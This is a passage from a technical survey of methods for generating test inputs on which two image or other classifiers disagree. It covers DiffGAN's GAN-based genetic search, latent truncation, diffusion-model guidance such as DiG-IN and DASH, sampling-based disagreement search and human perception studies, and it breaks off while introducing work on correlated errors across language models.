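DiffGAN, by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, is the most fully tested black-box method of this kind for finding disagreement inputs. It is designed for testers who have no access to the models' training data, so it trains its GAN on the test set and five altered copies of each image (rotated, shifted, sheared, blurred, or changed in brightness). For digits, this gives 60,000 images. DiffGAN tries many training settings and keeps the GAN whose images are statistically closest to the real ones.

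The search begins with 100 random latent vectors, each a list of 100 numbers between −1 and 1. Because it needs no seed images, it isn't limited by the number of available photographs. In each round, it combines and changes the vectors, decodes them into images, runs both models on the images and saves every image on which the models disagree. It then chooses which vectors to use in the next round and repeats until time runs out.

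Crossover combines two parent vectors into two new ones. For each position $i$ in the parents $V_1$ and $V_2$, the first child gets

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1+\beta)\,V_1(i) + (1-\beta)\,V_2(i)\big],$$

and the second gets the same with the parents exchanged. The random number $\beta$ controls how far the children are from the parents. If the parents have 0.2 and 0.6 at some position, $\beta = 0.5$ gives children with 0.3 and 0.5, and $\beta = 1.5$ gives 0.1 and 0.7. The average stays at 0.4, so the children lie around the same midpoint as their parents. Mutation then adds a random amount, usually a small one, to a few of the numbers. This lets the search reach points that no combination of the current vectors would give.

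DiffGAN decides which vectors survive by scoring the image generated from each one on disagreement and diversity. The disagreement score is the distance between the two models' probabilities, plus 1 if their labels differ. To score diversity, DiffGAN sorts the images it has already saved into groups of similar ones, picks a typical image from each group, and measures the pixel distance from the new image to the nearest of these.

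Adding the two scores together would require a decision on how much diversity is worth how much disagreement. The genetic algorithm NSGA-II avoids this. It ranks one candidate above another only if it is at least as good on both goals and better on one. Take four images with these scores for disagreement and diversity:

| Image | Disagreement | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.30 | 0.05 |
| Q | 1.10 | 0.30 |
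| R | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| S | 1.05 | 0.20 |

Q is better than S on both goals, so S drops to a lower group. P, Q and R stay in the top group because none of them is better than another on both goals. If there isn't room for the whole group, NSGA-II prefers candidates whose scores differ most from the others', which keeps a range of compromises in the population. The models agree on image R, so DiffGAN does not save it as a result, but its vector may still produce useful children.

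After the search, DiffGAN removes images that the GAN's discriminator rejects and images that do not sufficiently resemble any real one.

### What DiffGAN found

Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared DiffGAN with the mutation tool DRfuzz on eight pairs of classifiers, four trained on MNIST digits and four on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The models in a pair differed in accuracy by 0.24 to 3.68 percentage points. DRfuzz normally looks for inputs that the old model got right and the updated one gets wrong, so the team changed it to keep every disagreement. Each tool ran three times on each pair for one, two and three hours. The table gives the average number of disagreement inputs after three hours, calculated from the individual runs.

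| Pair | Main difference | Disagreements in 10,000 test images | DRfuzz | DiffGAN | DiffGAN ÷ DRfuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 | Architecture | 82 | 4,563 | 10,518 | 2.3 |
| MNIST 2 | Training data | 95 | 4,773 | 7,089 | 1.5 |
| MNIST 3 | Optimizer | 268 | 10,198 | 15,543 | 1.5 |
| MNIST 4 | Training settings | 112 | 3,596 | 13,388 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 1 | Architecture | 1,993 | 63,663 | 198,807 | 3.1 |
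| CIFAR-10 2 | Training data | 618 | 19,821 | 165,041 | 8.3 |
| CIFAR-10 3 | Optimizer | 959 | 33,396 | 213,774 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10 4 | Training settings | 1,750 | 63,154 | 227,665 | 3.6 |

DiffGAN found four times as many disagreement inputs on average over all pairs and time limits, which matches the paper's main claim. The ratio was 2.7 for digits and 5.3 for photographs. For digits, it fell from 3.5 after one hour to 2.3 after three.

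In three hours, DiffGAN found 58 to 267 times as many disagreements as there are in the test set. These multiples are weak evidence that the search is good, because running two small classifiers on the 10,000 test images takes only seconds. Images generated from random latent vectors by the same GAN would be a more useful baseline, but the experiments do not include one. The paper's table of percentage improvements for CIFAR-10 also does not match its counts. For the fourth pair after two hours, the table lists 147,930%, but the counts imply about 8,000%.

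DiffGAN produced more images than DRfuzz, and a larger share of them were valid. Three people judged samples from the two-hour runs and found 80% to 91% of DiffGAN's digits valid, compared with 75% to 82% of DRfuzz's. For the two pairs of photograph models they checked, the shares were 71% and 78% for DiffGAN and 58% and 67% for DRfuzz. Counting only valid images would increase DiffGAN's lead by 1% to 22%, depending on the pair. But more than a fifth of its photographs were invalid even after filtering.

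DiffGAN's images were also more varied in all 24 comparisons, as measured by how much the images in a sample differed in visual features extracted by a neural network. Its smallest advantage was under 3%.

The search over-represented the weaker classifier's faults. On 1,000 valid digits for the first pair, only the stronger classifier was right on 742, only the weaker one on 121, and neither on 137. When just one was right, it was the weaker one 14% of the time, compared with about a third of the time on the ordinary test images where they disagreed. This is fine for finding faults, but a tester shouldn't use these proportions to estimate how the models compare in normal use.

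Aghababaeyan and colleagues also used the images to train a selector that predicts, from the image alone, which of two classifiers will be right. This could save computing in a car that has several classifiers but can run only one at a time. On test images drawn equally from both tools, selectors trained on DiffGAN's images chose correctly 79% to 87% of the time, and those trained on DRfuzz's images 70% to 78%. For the first digit pair, the DiffGAN selector scored 87% and the DRfuzz selector 78%. Always trusting the stronger classifier would have scored about 74%, by the proportions above, so the DiffGAN selector had learned much more than which classifier is usually better.

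To check that both goals are needed, Aghababaeyan and colleagues ran the search for the first photograph pair with each goal alone:

| Goals | Disagreement inputs | Geometric diversity | Shannon diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement only | 109,146 | 739 | 0.56 million |
| Diversity only | 14,538 | 2,656 | 3.08 million |
| Both | 80,700 | 2,397 | 2.79 million |

Geometric diversity is the feature-based measure just described, and Shannon diversity measures the variety of pixel values. Searching for both disagreement and diversity found about a quarter fewer disagreement inputs than searching for disagreement alone, but kept 90% of the geometric diversity reached with diversity alone. The search for disagreement alone tended to return many similar images. Results were much the same for a second photograph pair, where the search found 90,811 inputs with disagreement alone, 11,746 with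 diversity alone and 62,596 with both. I would keep both goals, since a developer gains little from the extra 28,000 images if they repeat the same few faults.

### Which generator suits which data

DiffGAN uses a simple GAN, but the same search works with any model that has a latent space. Maryam and colleagues compared variational autoencoders, GANs and a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step. The diffusion model was adapted from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which also takes a text prompt. They used the same genetic algorithm with all three to try to make a classifier mislabel images, starting from 100 seeds for each generator and dataset. They discarded any seed that the classifier already got wrong. Then 364 people judged the results.

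The table shows the results for the larger of two starting mutation sizes. The first number is how many images the classifier mislabelled and both human judges considered valid. The number in brackets is how many of those still belonged to the original class.

| Data | Variational autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 73 (36) | 67 (42) | 35 (12) |
| House numbers | 26 (8) | 30 (15) | 22 (4) |
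| CIFAR-10 photographs | 12 (4) | 22 (5) | 54 (37) |
| ImageNet teddy bears | 14 (9) | 71 (23) | 82 (46) |
| ImageNet pizzas | 20 (15) | 86 (44) | 73 (63) |

Maryam and colleagues conclude that simple generators are enough for simple data and that diffusion models are better for complex photographs. They rely mainly on the numbers in brackets, because a test of a single classifier counts a change in its label as an error, which is valid only if the correct label stays the same. With two models and a judge who labels the new images, the first number is the better guide, and by it the GAN beats the diffusion model on pizzas and comes fairly close on teddy bears. However, all these images fooled one classifier, and a second might have made the same mistake, so neither number counts the inputs on which two models disagree.

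Generation speed also matters, because a search generates many images. On the same graphics card, the GAN for CIFAR-10 took 1.7 milliseconds per image and the diffusion model took 1.9 seconds. At that rate, the diffusion model would generate about 1,900 images in an hour, while DiffGAN found over 60,000 disagreement inputs in an hour for every pair of models trained on photographs. Newer diffusion models that need only a few steps are faster, but a tester would still want a search that uses fewer images.

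For a variational autoencoder, the main choice is how complex to make it. In the later SINVAD study, autoencoders with very few latent dimensions turned an unusual 7 into a 3, a 4 or a 9 when they encoded and decoded it. For small versions of ImageNet photographs, a classifier's accuracy was 67.4% on the originals, 59.5% after encoding and decoding with a very deep autoencoder, and 32.6% with a simple one. Before searching, a tester can encode and decode the seeds with no other change and run both models under test on the results. If the models disagree much more often on these than on the originals, the decoder is causing many of the disagreements.

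### Staying near typical images, or moving towards another class

In 2026, two papers examined how far a search should move in the latent space. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, studied truncation, which pulls latent numbers $w$ towards their average $\bar{w}$:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 < \psi \leq 1.$$

Truncation with $\psi = 1$ changes nothing, and a smaller $\psi$ gives more typical images and less variety. For digits, two people accepted 11 of 25 images without truncation, 20 at $\psi = 0.6$ and 17 at $\psi = 0.5$. The average visual difference between accepted images fell from 0.194 without truncation to 0.152 at $\psi = 0.6$ and 0.143 at $\psi = 0.5$. For CIFAR-10, the number accepted rose from 13 without truncation to 17 at $\psi = 0.6$. The improvement for digits is fairly clear, but 25 images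 per setting are too few to show whether 0.6 is better than 0.5.

They also tried lowering $\psi$ separately for each starting image until the image passed their checks. For digits, this took about 11 starting images per accepted result, compared with 23 at a fixed $\psi$ of 0.6. On CIFAR-10, the number barely fell. In a simpler method, they lowered $\psi$ step by step and stopped when the classifier's answer changed. One unreadable digit became readable at $\psi = 0.55$, and the classifier then got it wrong.

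These experiments tested one classifier at a time. To compare two, a tester would lower $\psi$ until their answers differ. Strong truncation would probably make disagreements rarer, since it moves images towards the typical cases that two accurate models both classify correctly. Merabishvili and colleagues accept a starting image only if the classifier under test assigns it the intended class with high confidence. If a tester uses model A for this check, the search will start only from images that A classifies confidently, and the comparison will favour A. An independent classifier or a person should do the check instead.

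Duan and colleagues' tool, LATTE, controls the direction of the search. It encodes a seed and an example from another class, called an anchor, moves the seed's latent numbers part of the way towards the anchor's, and decodes the result. The generative model is a type of variational autoencoder whose latent numbers must come from a fixed, learned list, so after each move LATTE replaces the new numbers with the nearest entries on the list. This helps to keep the image plausible. With ten classes and five anchors from each of the other nine, one seed gives 45 images, each moved towards a different anchor.

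They tested this on five datasets and ten models, using both single models and pairs. For pairs, they counted the images that the two models labeled differently. They report finding more failures, and more varied ones, than SINVAD and two other latent-space tools did with the same budget. They measured how far the images had moved in meaning from their seeds only for single models, so that measurement doesn't cover disagreement inputs.

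Unlike DiffGAN, LATTE makes images without using the models' outputs, so a tester can make one pool of images, run any number of models on it, and select the images with the highest disagreement scores for each pair. But moving from a 4 towards a 9 produces shapes that could be either, so the tester needs to keep the moves small or select only disagreements on which both models are confident.

### What the generator cannot produce

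Most of this evidence comes from images of 28 by 28 or 32 by 32 pixels. Larger photographs are harder to generate and check. Aghababaeyan and colleagues avoided even a reduced version of ImageNet because people would have had to sort its images into 200 similar-looking classes. Duan and colleagues include ImageNet, as do Maryam and colleagues, who cover only two of its classes. These experiments differ greatly from a search for disagreements between two classifiers of medical scans.

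A latent search is also limited to what the generator can produce. GANs sometimes have mode collapse, in which the generator learns only some of the variety in its data. Aghababaeyan and colleagues try to prevent this with the altered copies and the diversity goal, but the diversity goal can only spread the search over images the GAN can make. Kang and colleagues give the example of a face dataset with few people of some ethnicity. A generator trained on it will rarely produce such faces, so a search is unlikely to reveal that one of two face-recognition models fails on them.

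DiffGAN trains its generator on the test set, which usually comes from the same source as the models' training data and so has the same gaps. If neither set contains snow, the GAN can't learn to generate it. A large collection of inputs from actual use is a better source. Plain GANs and variational autoencoders train without labels, so this collection can include kinds of input that no one has yet added to the test set.

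The tester also has to train a generator for each kind of data, and the time limits in the DiffGAN experiments do not include that training. On digits, each training run took 6 to 10 minutes for 60,000 to 100,000 images, but choosing the settings requires many runs. Maryam and colleagues' GAN took 7.5 hours to train for CIFAR-10 and 15 days for ImageNet. One generator can serve every pair of models for the same task, so the training time is easier to justify for a team that compares models often. For ordinary photographs, a tester can start from a generator that is already trained. Aghababaeyan and colleagues suggest this for DiffGAN but have not tried it. Maryam and colleagues adapted Stable Diffusion to ImageNet images in 30 minutes, one class at a time.

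## Steering a diffusion model by the outputs of the models under test

A latent search usually needs a generator trained for the task, which can only produce variations on its own training data. Text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion reduce both problems. Their training data are huge collections of captioned web images, so they can draw a red square even if the models under test were trained only on red circles and blue squares. Most are diffusion models, which build an image in many small steps. A tester can use the disagreement score to choose among the finished images or to influence the steps.

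### How noise becomes an image

During training, a diffusion model receives real images with random noise added and learns to predict the noise. If $z_0$ is a clean image and $\epsilon$ is the noise, the noisy image at step $t$ is

$$z_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 (almost no noise) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). Generation runs the other way and starts from pure noise, $z_T$. At each step, the network predicts the noise $\hat\epsilon$. The sampler uses the prediction to estimate the finished image and then puts slightly less noise back:

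$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat\epsilon.$$

If one number in the image has a noisy value of 1.0, the predicted noise is 0.5 and $\alpha_t = 0.36$, the estimate of its clean value is $(1.0 - 0.8 \times 0.5)/0.6 = 1.0$. If the next $\alpha$ is 0.64, the new value is $0.8 \times 1.0 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.1$. The estimate of the clean value improves as the noise shrinks.

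Stable Diffusion does this in the latent space of a variational autoencoder and then decodes the result. A text encoder turns the prompt into another set of numbers, the conditioning, which the network uses at every step. The sampler makes one prediction with the prompt and one with an empty prompt, then exaggerates the difference between them so that the image follows the prompt more closely.

The sampler above adds no new randomness during denoising, so the starting noise and the conditioning determine the image. A tester can change the image by changing either one or by adjusting each denoising step.

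### Generating many images and keeping the best

The simplest method, sample-and-rank, needs no gradients. The tester writes prompts describing inputs that the models will meet in use, such as "a photograph of a delivery van in the rain", and generates many images from each. The models under test classify the images, and the tester keeps those with the highest disagreement scores. This works like selection from a pool, except that a generator makes the pool.

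If a share $r$ of the generated images are disagreement inputs, the chance of getting at least one among $N$ independent images is

$$1 - (1-r)^N.$$

With $r = 1\%$, 100 images give a 63% chance of finding at least one disagreement. The table shows how generation time grows as disagreements become rarer, at the 1.9 seconds per image that Maryam and colleagues measured for their diffusion model.

| Share of images that are disagreement inputs | Chance of at least one in 100 images | Images needed for a 95% chance | Generation time |
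|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 29 | 55 seconds |
| 1% | 63% | 299 | 9 minutes |
| 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 | 95 minutes |
| 0.01% | 1% | 29,956 | 16 hours |

Sample-and-rank also estimates how often the models disagree on each kind of image, which guided sampling cannot do. Its images are ordinary outputs of the generator, so ranking them does not make them less realistic.

The selected images can still lack variety. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, used this procedure to improve image quality, generating images from many starting noises and keeping those that a scoring model rated highest. When the scoring model was a classifier, the images matched their labels better but became less varied as the number of candidates grew. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking, because the search increasingly returns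 whatever the scoring model is biased towards. With a disagreement score, the top 100 images might all show the same quirk of one model. Capping the number of images per predicted label, as in the MAD competition, would limit this.

Ma and colleagues' alternative is zero-order search, which starts from a random noise sample, tries several others a fixed distance away, moves to the best and repeats. It needs only the scores, so a tester can use it as a black-box method. They also tried following the true gradient of the score back to the starting noise, but on ImageNet this took more computation and did not perform significantly better than zero-order search.

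Judging images before they are finished also saves computation. The method in *Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) scores the intermediate states and devotes more computation to the promising ones.

### Guiding the generator with gradients

Guided generation still uses gradients, so it usually needs access to the weights of the models under test. Unlike DeepXplore, which changes pixels directly, it changes the starting noise, the conditioning or the half-finished image, and the generator then produces the pixels.

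The older form, classifier guidance, adds a push to each denoising step. As *Generative Models* (2026) explains, it follows from Bayes' theorem. For an image $z_t$ and a label $y$,

$$\nabla \ln p(z_t \mid y) = \nabla \ln p(z_t) + \nabla \ln p(y \mid z_t).$$

The first term on the right, which the diffusion model supplies, is the direction in which the image becomes more plausible. The second is the direction in which a classifier becomes more confident of $y$. The sampler multiplies the second term by a guidance strength $\lambda$. It ignores the classifier when $\lambda = 0$, and the sum is the exact gradient for images of class $y$ only when $\lambda = 1$.

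To look for disagreement, a tester replaces the classifier's term with one term for each model under test. With $a$ and $b$ as two different labels, the push is

$$\lambda\,\big[\nabla \ln p_A(a \mid z_t) + \nabla \ln p_B(b \mid z_t)\big].$$

Standard classifier guidance requires a classifier trained on noisy images, but the models under test were usually trained only on clean ones. A common workaround is to run them on $\hat z_0$, the current estimate of the finished image.

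### DiG-IN

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, leave the denoising steps alone and optimise what goes into them. They use Stable Diffusion with 25 denoising steps and adjust the starting noise and the conditioning, with a separate copy of the conditioning for each step. They also adjust the empty-prompt numbers. For a chosen class $y$ and classifiers $f$ and $g$, they maximise

$$p_f(y \mid x) - p_g(y \mid x),$$

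where $x$ is the finished image. The score runs from −1 to 1. If both classifiers are 95% confident of the class, it is 0, and if $f$ stays at 95% while $g$ drops to 5%, it is 0.9.

The search starts from random noise and the prompt "a photograph of a" followed by the class name. In each of 15 iterations, it generates the complete image, computes the score, traces the gradient back through all 25 generation steps and changes the inputs slightly. To discourage speckle that fools a classifier, it averages the score over 16 random crops of the image with a little noise added.

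The 15 rounds take as many denoising steps as generating 15 ordinary images. If the gradients triple the computation, which is a rough guess, the tester could have generated 45 ordinary images instead. The chance that the models disagree on at least one of those is 99% if they disagree on one image in ten, but only 36% if they disagree on one in a hundred. Guidance is therefore most useful when disagreements are rare.

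Augustin and colleagues first compared a standard classifier with an adversarially robust one, trained to resist small pixel changes. Both gave most of the initial images the right label with high confidence. The optimised images kept the objects' shapes but had smooth, cartoon-like surfaces, and the standard classifier's confidence fell to zero while the robust one's rose. When they reversed the objective, the images gained texture and the shapes changed a lot. This fits earlier evidence that robust classifiers rely more on shape and standard ones more on texture. A person can still recognise the cartoon-like objects, so the standard model is wrong about them, but this matters only if its users will submit drawings or similar pictures.

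The second comparison was between ConvNeXt-B, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and a zero-shot CLIP classifier. The latter has no training on ImageNet's classes. It compares the image with the text of each class name and picks the closest match. The guided images showed that it often responds to parts of a name:

| Class CLIP predicted | What the image showed |
|---|---|
| Waffle iron | A waffle |
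| Steel arch bridge | A stone arch bridge, which ImageNet calls a viaduct |
| Wooden spoon | A spoon on a wooden table |
| Space bar | The words "space bar" in front of outer space |

The same failures appeared when Augustin and colleagues replaced ConvNeXt-B with a different ImageNet classifier, which suggests that the failures come from CLIP. CLIP also makes the bridge error on ordinary test data, labeling 14% of ImageNet's viaduct photographs as steel arch bridges.

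Their third comparison, between ConvNeXt-B and a vision transformer, gave subtler results. ConvNeXt-B classified an image of an empty wine glass as "goblet", and the transformer classified it as "red wine". Augustin and colleagues count both labels as wrong because the image contains no object from ImageNet's list of classes.

All this evidence consists of examples, and the experiments do not measure how often the search succeeds or how many distinct failures it finds. The objective requires a separate search for each class in each direction, or 2,000 searches for two models and ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Like a latent search, the method misses inputs that the generator cannot produce.

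### Checking the finding on real photographs

CLIP's failure on a generated image of a stone bridge only suggests that it will fail on real ones. Augustin and colleagues therefore searched LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned web images, using descriptions of the generated images, such as "an image of an arch bridge". They found real photographs that reproduced all four errors. The search returned many for bridges and spoons but only a few for the space bar pattern, so the space bar failure is probably rare in use. ConvNeXt-B also confidently classified some real waffles as a waffle iron, so the two models shared that mistake.

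Two years later, Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, built this check into the method. They looked for images on which a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, reports an object that is absent. One model in the comparison was the vision-language model, and the other was an object detector that stood in for a human judge. They optimised the conditioning of a diffusion model that needs only one step, minimising

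$$-\log p_{\text{VLM}}(\text{"Yes"} \mid x) \;-\; \log\big(1 - p_{\text{det}}(\text{object} \mid x)\big).$$

The first term rewards images for which the model answers yes to "Can you see a leopard in this image?", and the second rewards images in which the detector finds no leopard. The generated images served only as search queries. For each of 380 objects, Augustin and colleagues made 50 queries, retrieved the 20 most similar real images for each query from a cleaned version of LAION-5B, and kept those that still produced the disagreement. They then retrieved 50 neighbours of each image they kept to see whether the failure was systematic, and grouped the results by similarity.

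For the model PaliGemma, searching with the optimised queries found 221,700 real images in 3,895 groups. Searching with text queries written by a language model found 99,300 images in 1,892 groups. The optimised queries also led to failures that would be hard to guess, such as PaliGemma reporting leopards in pictures of beads and another model reporting dams in pictures of cartoon frogs.

People checked 3,800 of the images found for PaliGemma. The object was present in 5.2% and the answer was unclear in another 7.8%, so PaliGemma was wrong on about 87%. Among other vision-language models, one version of LLaVA-NeXT made the same mistake on 43% of the images found for PaliGemma and Llama 3.2 on 10%, so PaliGemma and Llama 3.2 disagreed on roughly 90%. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may fail on different images, but the procedure does not depend on the model.

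Like images in any other pool, the retrieved images have the advantage of being real, but they are limited to what somebody has posted.

### Disagreement as a probability distribution

DiG-IN searches for the image with the highest score. Kıral, Aydın and Birbil (2025), in *Guided Data Generation for Understanding Model Behavior*, instead draw samples from a distribution that gives more weight to inputs with higher disagreement. They define a guidance function $G(x)$ that is low where the models disagree, and sample from

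$$p(x) \propto e^{-G(x)/\tau}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the samples concentrate where $G$ is lowest. For two binary classifiers, $G$ measures how far model A's prediction is from the opposite of model B's label. A second term can keep $x$ near a chosen real example.

With the usual logarithmic loss, and without the second term, $e^{-G(x)}$ is the probability that A gives to the label B rejects. If this probability is 0.70 at one point and 0.02 at another, the first point gets 35 times the weight of the second at $\tau = 1$, and $35^2 = 1{,}225$ times the weight at $\tau = 0.5$.

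The samples come from a noisy walk. From the current point, the method proposes

$$x' = x - \frac{\eta}{\tau}\nabla G(x) + \sqrt{2\eta}\,\xi,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi$ is random noise. The gradient pulls the walk towards disagreement, and the noise keeps it exploring. The method then accepts or rejects the proposal by a rule that makes the visited points follow $p(x)$ in the long run.

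The paper's smallest example uses points on a plane in two concentric rings, one red and one blue. Kıral and colleagues trained two support vector machines, which are classifiers that place their boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. The two use different kernels, the functions that measure how similar two points are. One kernel decreases with distance, and the other is a cubic polynomial. When the walk was steered towards disagreement, its points gathered around the centre, inside the inner ring, where there are no training data.

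A second walk, which looked for points where the first classifier was undecided, found an unexpected extra boundary at the centre, shaped like a small ring. Similarity fades with distance under this classifier's kernel, so at the centre the training points probably have little influence and a constant in the classifier's formula determines its output. A test set drawn from the two rings would never reveal this boundary. As with the red square, whether it matters depends on whether such points occur in use.

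Kıral and colleagues also compared two models of credit risk, a logistic regression and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. The models were 70.5% and 71.8% accurate on the test set, and they disagreed on 5.5% of test applicants and 90.1% of generated applicants. XGBoost has no useful gradient, so this result also shows that the method works when one of the two models is a black box.

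Some of the generated applicants may be impossible. Compared with real applicants, the generated ones tended to have opened more accounts in the last 12 months but also to have gone longer since opening their latest account. An applicant can't have opened three accounts in the past year and none in the past two. The paper plots each feature separately, so the extreme values may belong to different applicants, but Kıral and colleagues leave constraints between features to future work. A tester with 1,000 real applications would find about 55 disagreements by running both models on them, and every one would involve a possible applicant.

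For images, they run the walk in the latent space of a generative model. With a small variational autoencoder for digits, they generated images that one network classifies as a 0 and another as a 1. They describe these images as amorphous, with features of both digits. The walk can also suggest what a single model relies on. Images guided towards ResNet-50's "goldfish" class were mostly orange, so they turned real goldfish photographs grey. This impaired the recognition of goldfish but not of zebras.

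The same view connects guidance with sample-and-rank. If $p_{\text{gen}}(x)$ is the distribution of a generator's ordinary images, a tester would like samples from

$$p_{\text{gen}}(x)\, e^{-G(x)/\tau}.$$

Sample-and-rank approximates this by discarding images with low disagreement, and guidance does so by moving towards high disagreement during generation. *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) reports a similar result for training data, where steering a diffusion model towards images on which a learner is unsure approximates generating many images and keeping the hard ones.

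### What people see in the images

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, used the two-classifier form of guidance to make handwritten digits that different people would read as different digits. They pushed one classifier towards a 3, for example, and the other towards a 7, while a diffusion model kept the image close to real handwriting. They also made ambiguous images by pushing a single classifier towards equal probabilities for two digits.

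After removing unreliable participants, Wei and colleagues had 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 images, or roughly six answers per image. On close to 80% of the images, at least four in five answers were one or both of the two target digits. They count such an image as a success if each target digit also got at least 10% of the answers. With six answers, a single person choosing a target digit is enough for that digit to reach 10%. More than half of the images drew varied answers.

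Like SINVAD's ambiguous digits, such images are mostly useless for comparing two models, and a tester cannot rely on the classifiers to identify them. The correlation between one network's uncertainty and people's was 0.08 before Wei and colleagues trained it further on people's answers, and 0.74 afterwards. A model trained in this way could help remove ambiguous images before a judge sees them.

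Results can be hard to interpret even when the images are recognisable. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used a gradient-free search in a GAN's latent space to make 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet classifiers disagree. Ten people chose between the two predicted classes for each image. Each person agreed with the majority of the others about 86% of the time, so most of the images were clear to people. The four classifiers matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time.

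As with the ten reward models, these figures had to average about 50%, so the informative result is that no classifier stood out. When people's answers were simulated from one classifier's predictions, that classifier reached 85.5% to 87.9%. Seventeen robust classifiers that were not used to make the images agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Robust classifiers seem to rely on shape, but this evidently does not make them recognize objects the way people do.

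A study of face perception shows that optimised inputs can help separate models when ordinary inputs fail to. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (Golan, Guo and colleagues, 2022) compared six networks with the same architecture but different training tasks or data, to find which one's judgements of how different two faces look are closest to people's. The faces came from a 3D face model rather than a diffusion model. The face model turned 398 numbers for shape and texture into a picture, and the study optimised these numbers by passing gradients back through the rendering process.

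Their objective takes each network in turn as the ground truth. It scores a face highly when a second copy of that network, trained from a different random seed, predicts the first copy's judgements better than any other network does. Differences due only to the seed therefore don't raise the score, much as a same-model baseline removes them from a disagreement rate.

Ninety people judged the faces, 30 for each of three sets. With random faces, and with pairs chosen to cover a wide range of differences, no network predicted people's judgements significantly better than all the others. With the optimised faces, one network predicted them better than the other five, and a second optimised set gave the same result. That network had learned to recover, from a picture, the numbers the face model had used to generate a face, which, as Golan and colleagues point out, gave it an advantage on faces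 from that model.

They limited each of the 398 numbers to two standard deviations from the average. Limiting each number separately does not guarantee a realistic combination, because a face with every number at its limit would be about twice as far from the average face as a typical random one.

### Why realism and disagreement conflict

A simple calculation shows what guidance does to realism. Suppose that natural images vary along some direction $x$ in a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that each unit of movement raises the log of the disagreement weight by $s$. With guidance strength $\lambda$, the distribution of the images becomes

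$$e^{-x^2/2}\, e^{\lambda s x} \;\propto\; e^{-(x-\lambda s)^2/2}.$$

This is the same bell curve moved by $\lambda s$. If $s = 0.5$, a strength of $\lambda = 2$ moves the typical image by one standard deviation, which is still ordinary. A strength of 8 moves it by four, and only about one natural image in 30,000 lies beyond that point. Guidance reaches such images with little computation, while sample-and-rank would need tens of thousands of attempts.

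Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, measured this conflict by training a GAN on digits both to produce realistic images and to fool a fixed classifier. At each training step, they compared the directions in which the two goals pushed the generator's weights, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Random directions would rarely score more than 0.001 from zero. During training, the score moved towards −1.

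Some of this opposition is expected. When training settles on a compromise between two goals, their gradients must cancel, so they point in opposite directions even if the goals conflict only mildly. But the gradients opposed each other much less when Dunn and colleagues first trained the GAN on realism alone and added the second goal later, which is evidence that the conflict is not inevitable. The generator was already producing realistic images when the second goal was added, and some images that fooled the classifier were close to those.

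Even then, training tended to favor the second goal. Nearly all the images soon fooled the classifier but looked noticeably unrealistic. Dunn and colleagues therefore applied the second goal only at a random share of training steps, which they call the attack rate. With a lower rate, the images are more realistic but fewer of them fool the classifier. When they used the method on a large GAN for ImageNet photographs, an automatic measure of image quality typically fell from 70 to 12.

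This evidence concerns one classifier and a generator whose weights change. DiG-IN and classifier guidance leave the generator's weights fixed, so they cannot damage it, but strong enough guidance can still move the image outside the range the generator handles well.

Sampling without guidance has a drawback too, because many of the apparent classifier errors come from the generator. Dunn and colleagues also collected the images from an unmodified GAN that the classifier got wrong. People agreed with the intended digit on only 66% of these, compared with 80% for the GAN trained to fool the classifier. If a generator draws 1% of its digits incorrectly and the classifier mislabels 0.5% of the good ones, the generator is responsible for about two-thirds of the apparent errors. The better the models under test are, the larger the share of bad images in a ranked sample will be.

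A tester can use human labels to set the guidance strength, as with the limit on an image transformation. The right strength is the lowest one that yields enough inputs on which the models disagree but people still agree on the label.

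## When all the models share a mistake: training models to differ on generated inputs

Every method described so far misses mistakes that all the models under test share, such as classifying the coloured digits by colour alone. Training another copy with a new random seed seldom helps, because the copy usually learns the same easy feature. Instead, the tester can train an extra model that fits the same training data but is rewarded for disagreeing with the others on generated inputs outside that data, and then compare it with the original models.

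### How often models make the same mistake

Language models from different companies often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compares 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on 12,032 other questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly known connection were both wrong on about 22% of the four-option questions, or roughly 3,100, and gave different answers on only about four of those.

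Some of this overlap comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong option can lead otherwise unrelated models to the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because it was an attractive one. Whatever the cause, comparing the models doesn't reveal a mistake they all share.

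Accurate models also agree often simply because both are right, which makes raw agreement a poor measure of shared mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure called CAPA:

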